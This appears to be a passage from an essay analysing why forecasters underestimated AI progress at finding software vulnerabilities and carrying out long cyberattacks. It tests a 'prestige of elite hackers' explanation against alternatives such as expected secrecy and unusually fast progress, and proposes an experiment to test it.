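| Forecasters pictured elite hackers | Discovery forecast too late, long attacks too early, with creativity or rare skill as the reason | Discovery was late, but no dated forecast of long attacks has proved too early |
| They didn't extend existing trends | A fitted curve does better than judgement | For Cybench in 2025, a curve missed by two points and the median forecaster by 20 |
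| They expected companies to hide results | Forecasts too low only for published scores on dangerous skills | Cybench was far too low, and some forecasters gave this reason |
| Nobody asked them about discovery | Few forecasts, rather than wrong ones | None of the AI Digest survey's eleven questions concerned real vulnerabilities |
| Models improved unusually fast | Insiders caught out too, on attacks as well as discovery | AISI and the NCSC both underestimated long attacks |

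The best evidence against the prestige explanation is that forecasters underestimated AI on long attacks. A forecaster who imagined AI as a complete hacker would have expected a machine that finds zero-days to break into companies soon afterwards. The NCSC expected human experts to remain necessary for both tasks, but AI did both sooner than it expected. AISI then misjudged its own cyber range within a year. Progress was faster than people had prepared for, which explains these errors without assuming that admiration for elite hackers misled them.

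The AI Digest forecasters guessed too low on Cybench but were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, though research-level mathematics has at least as much prestige as hacking. Something specific to hacking probably held down their Cybench forecast, so the expected secrecy is a more plausible explanation than the prestige of hackers.

Expected secrecy can't explain what hackers told Bugcrowd, however, because those questions were about what AI could do, not what a company would admit to. It also doesn't explain the NCSC's January 2024 forecast, which comes closest to matching the prestige explanation. The forecast's claim that only already skilled attackers would gain much resembles the third step, but the NCSC was writing about human expertise in general, not elite talent, and it openly assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

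The agency's view was also partly right when it was written. Even Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model released later in 2024, never found Heelan's Linux flaw. Breadth and persistence helped only if the model had some chance of success on each attempt. Someone who said in 2023 that AI lacked the skill to find serious flaws was right about the models of the day, but was wrong to assume that the missing skill was rare and far off.

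The lack of forecasting questions about discovering vulnerabilities is the hardest explanation to separate from prestige, because prestige could have caused it. People who associate hacking with contests may ask about contest scores. But contest scores are also easier to verify than claims of discovery, so organisers who cared only about convenience would have chosen the same questions.

There is almost no direct evidence that the prestige of elite hackers changed anyone's forecast. Some AI Digest forecasters called Cybench hard, but they may have been picturing brilliant hackers or may simply have meant that the best AI had solved only a third of the tasks. Ptacek's account of scarce attention is about what protected software, not what forecasters believed, and he published it after Opus 4.6 had shown what AI could do.

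Researchers could test this explanation with a simple experiment. They could randomly assign forecasters to see either a few winning exploits from Pwn2Own or a random sample of CVE records, then ask both groups how many CVE records will credit an AI system by a given date. If the image of the elite hacker matters, the group that saw the Pwn2Own exploits should give lower numbers. Researchers could also ask both groups when AI will complete a long attack on a defended network, to see whether they expect that too soon.
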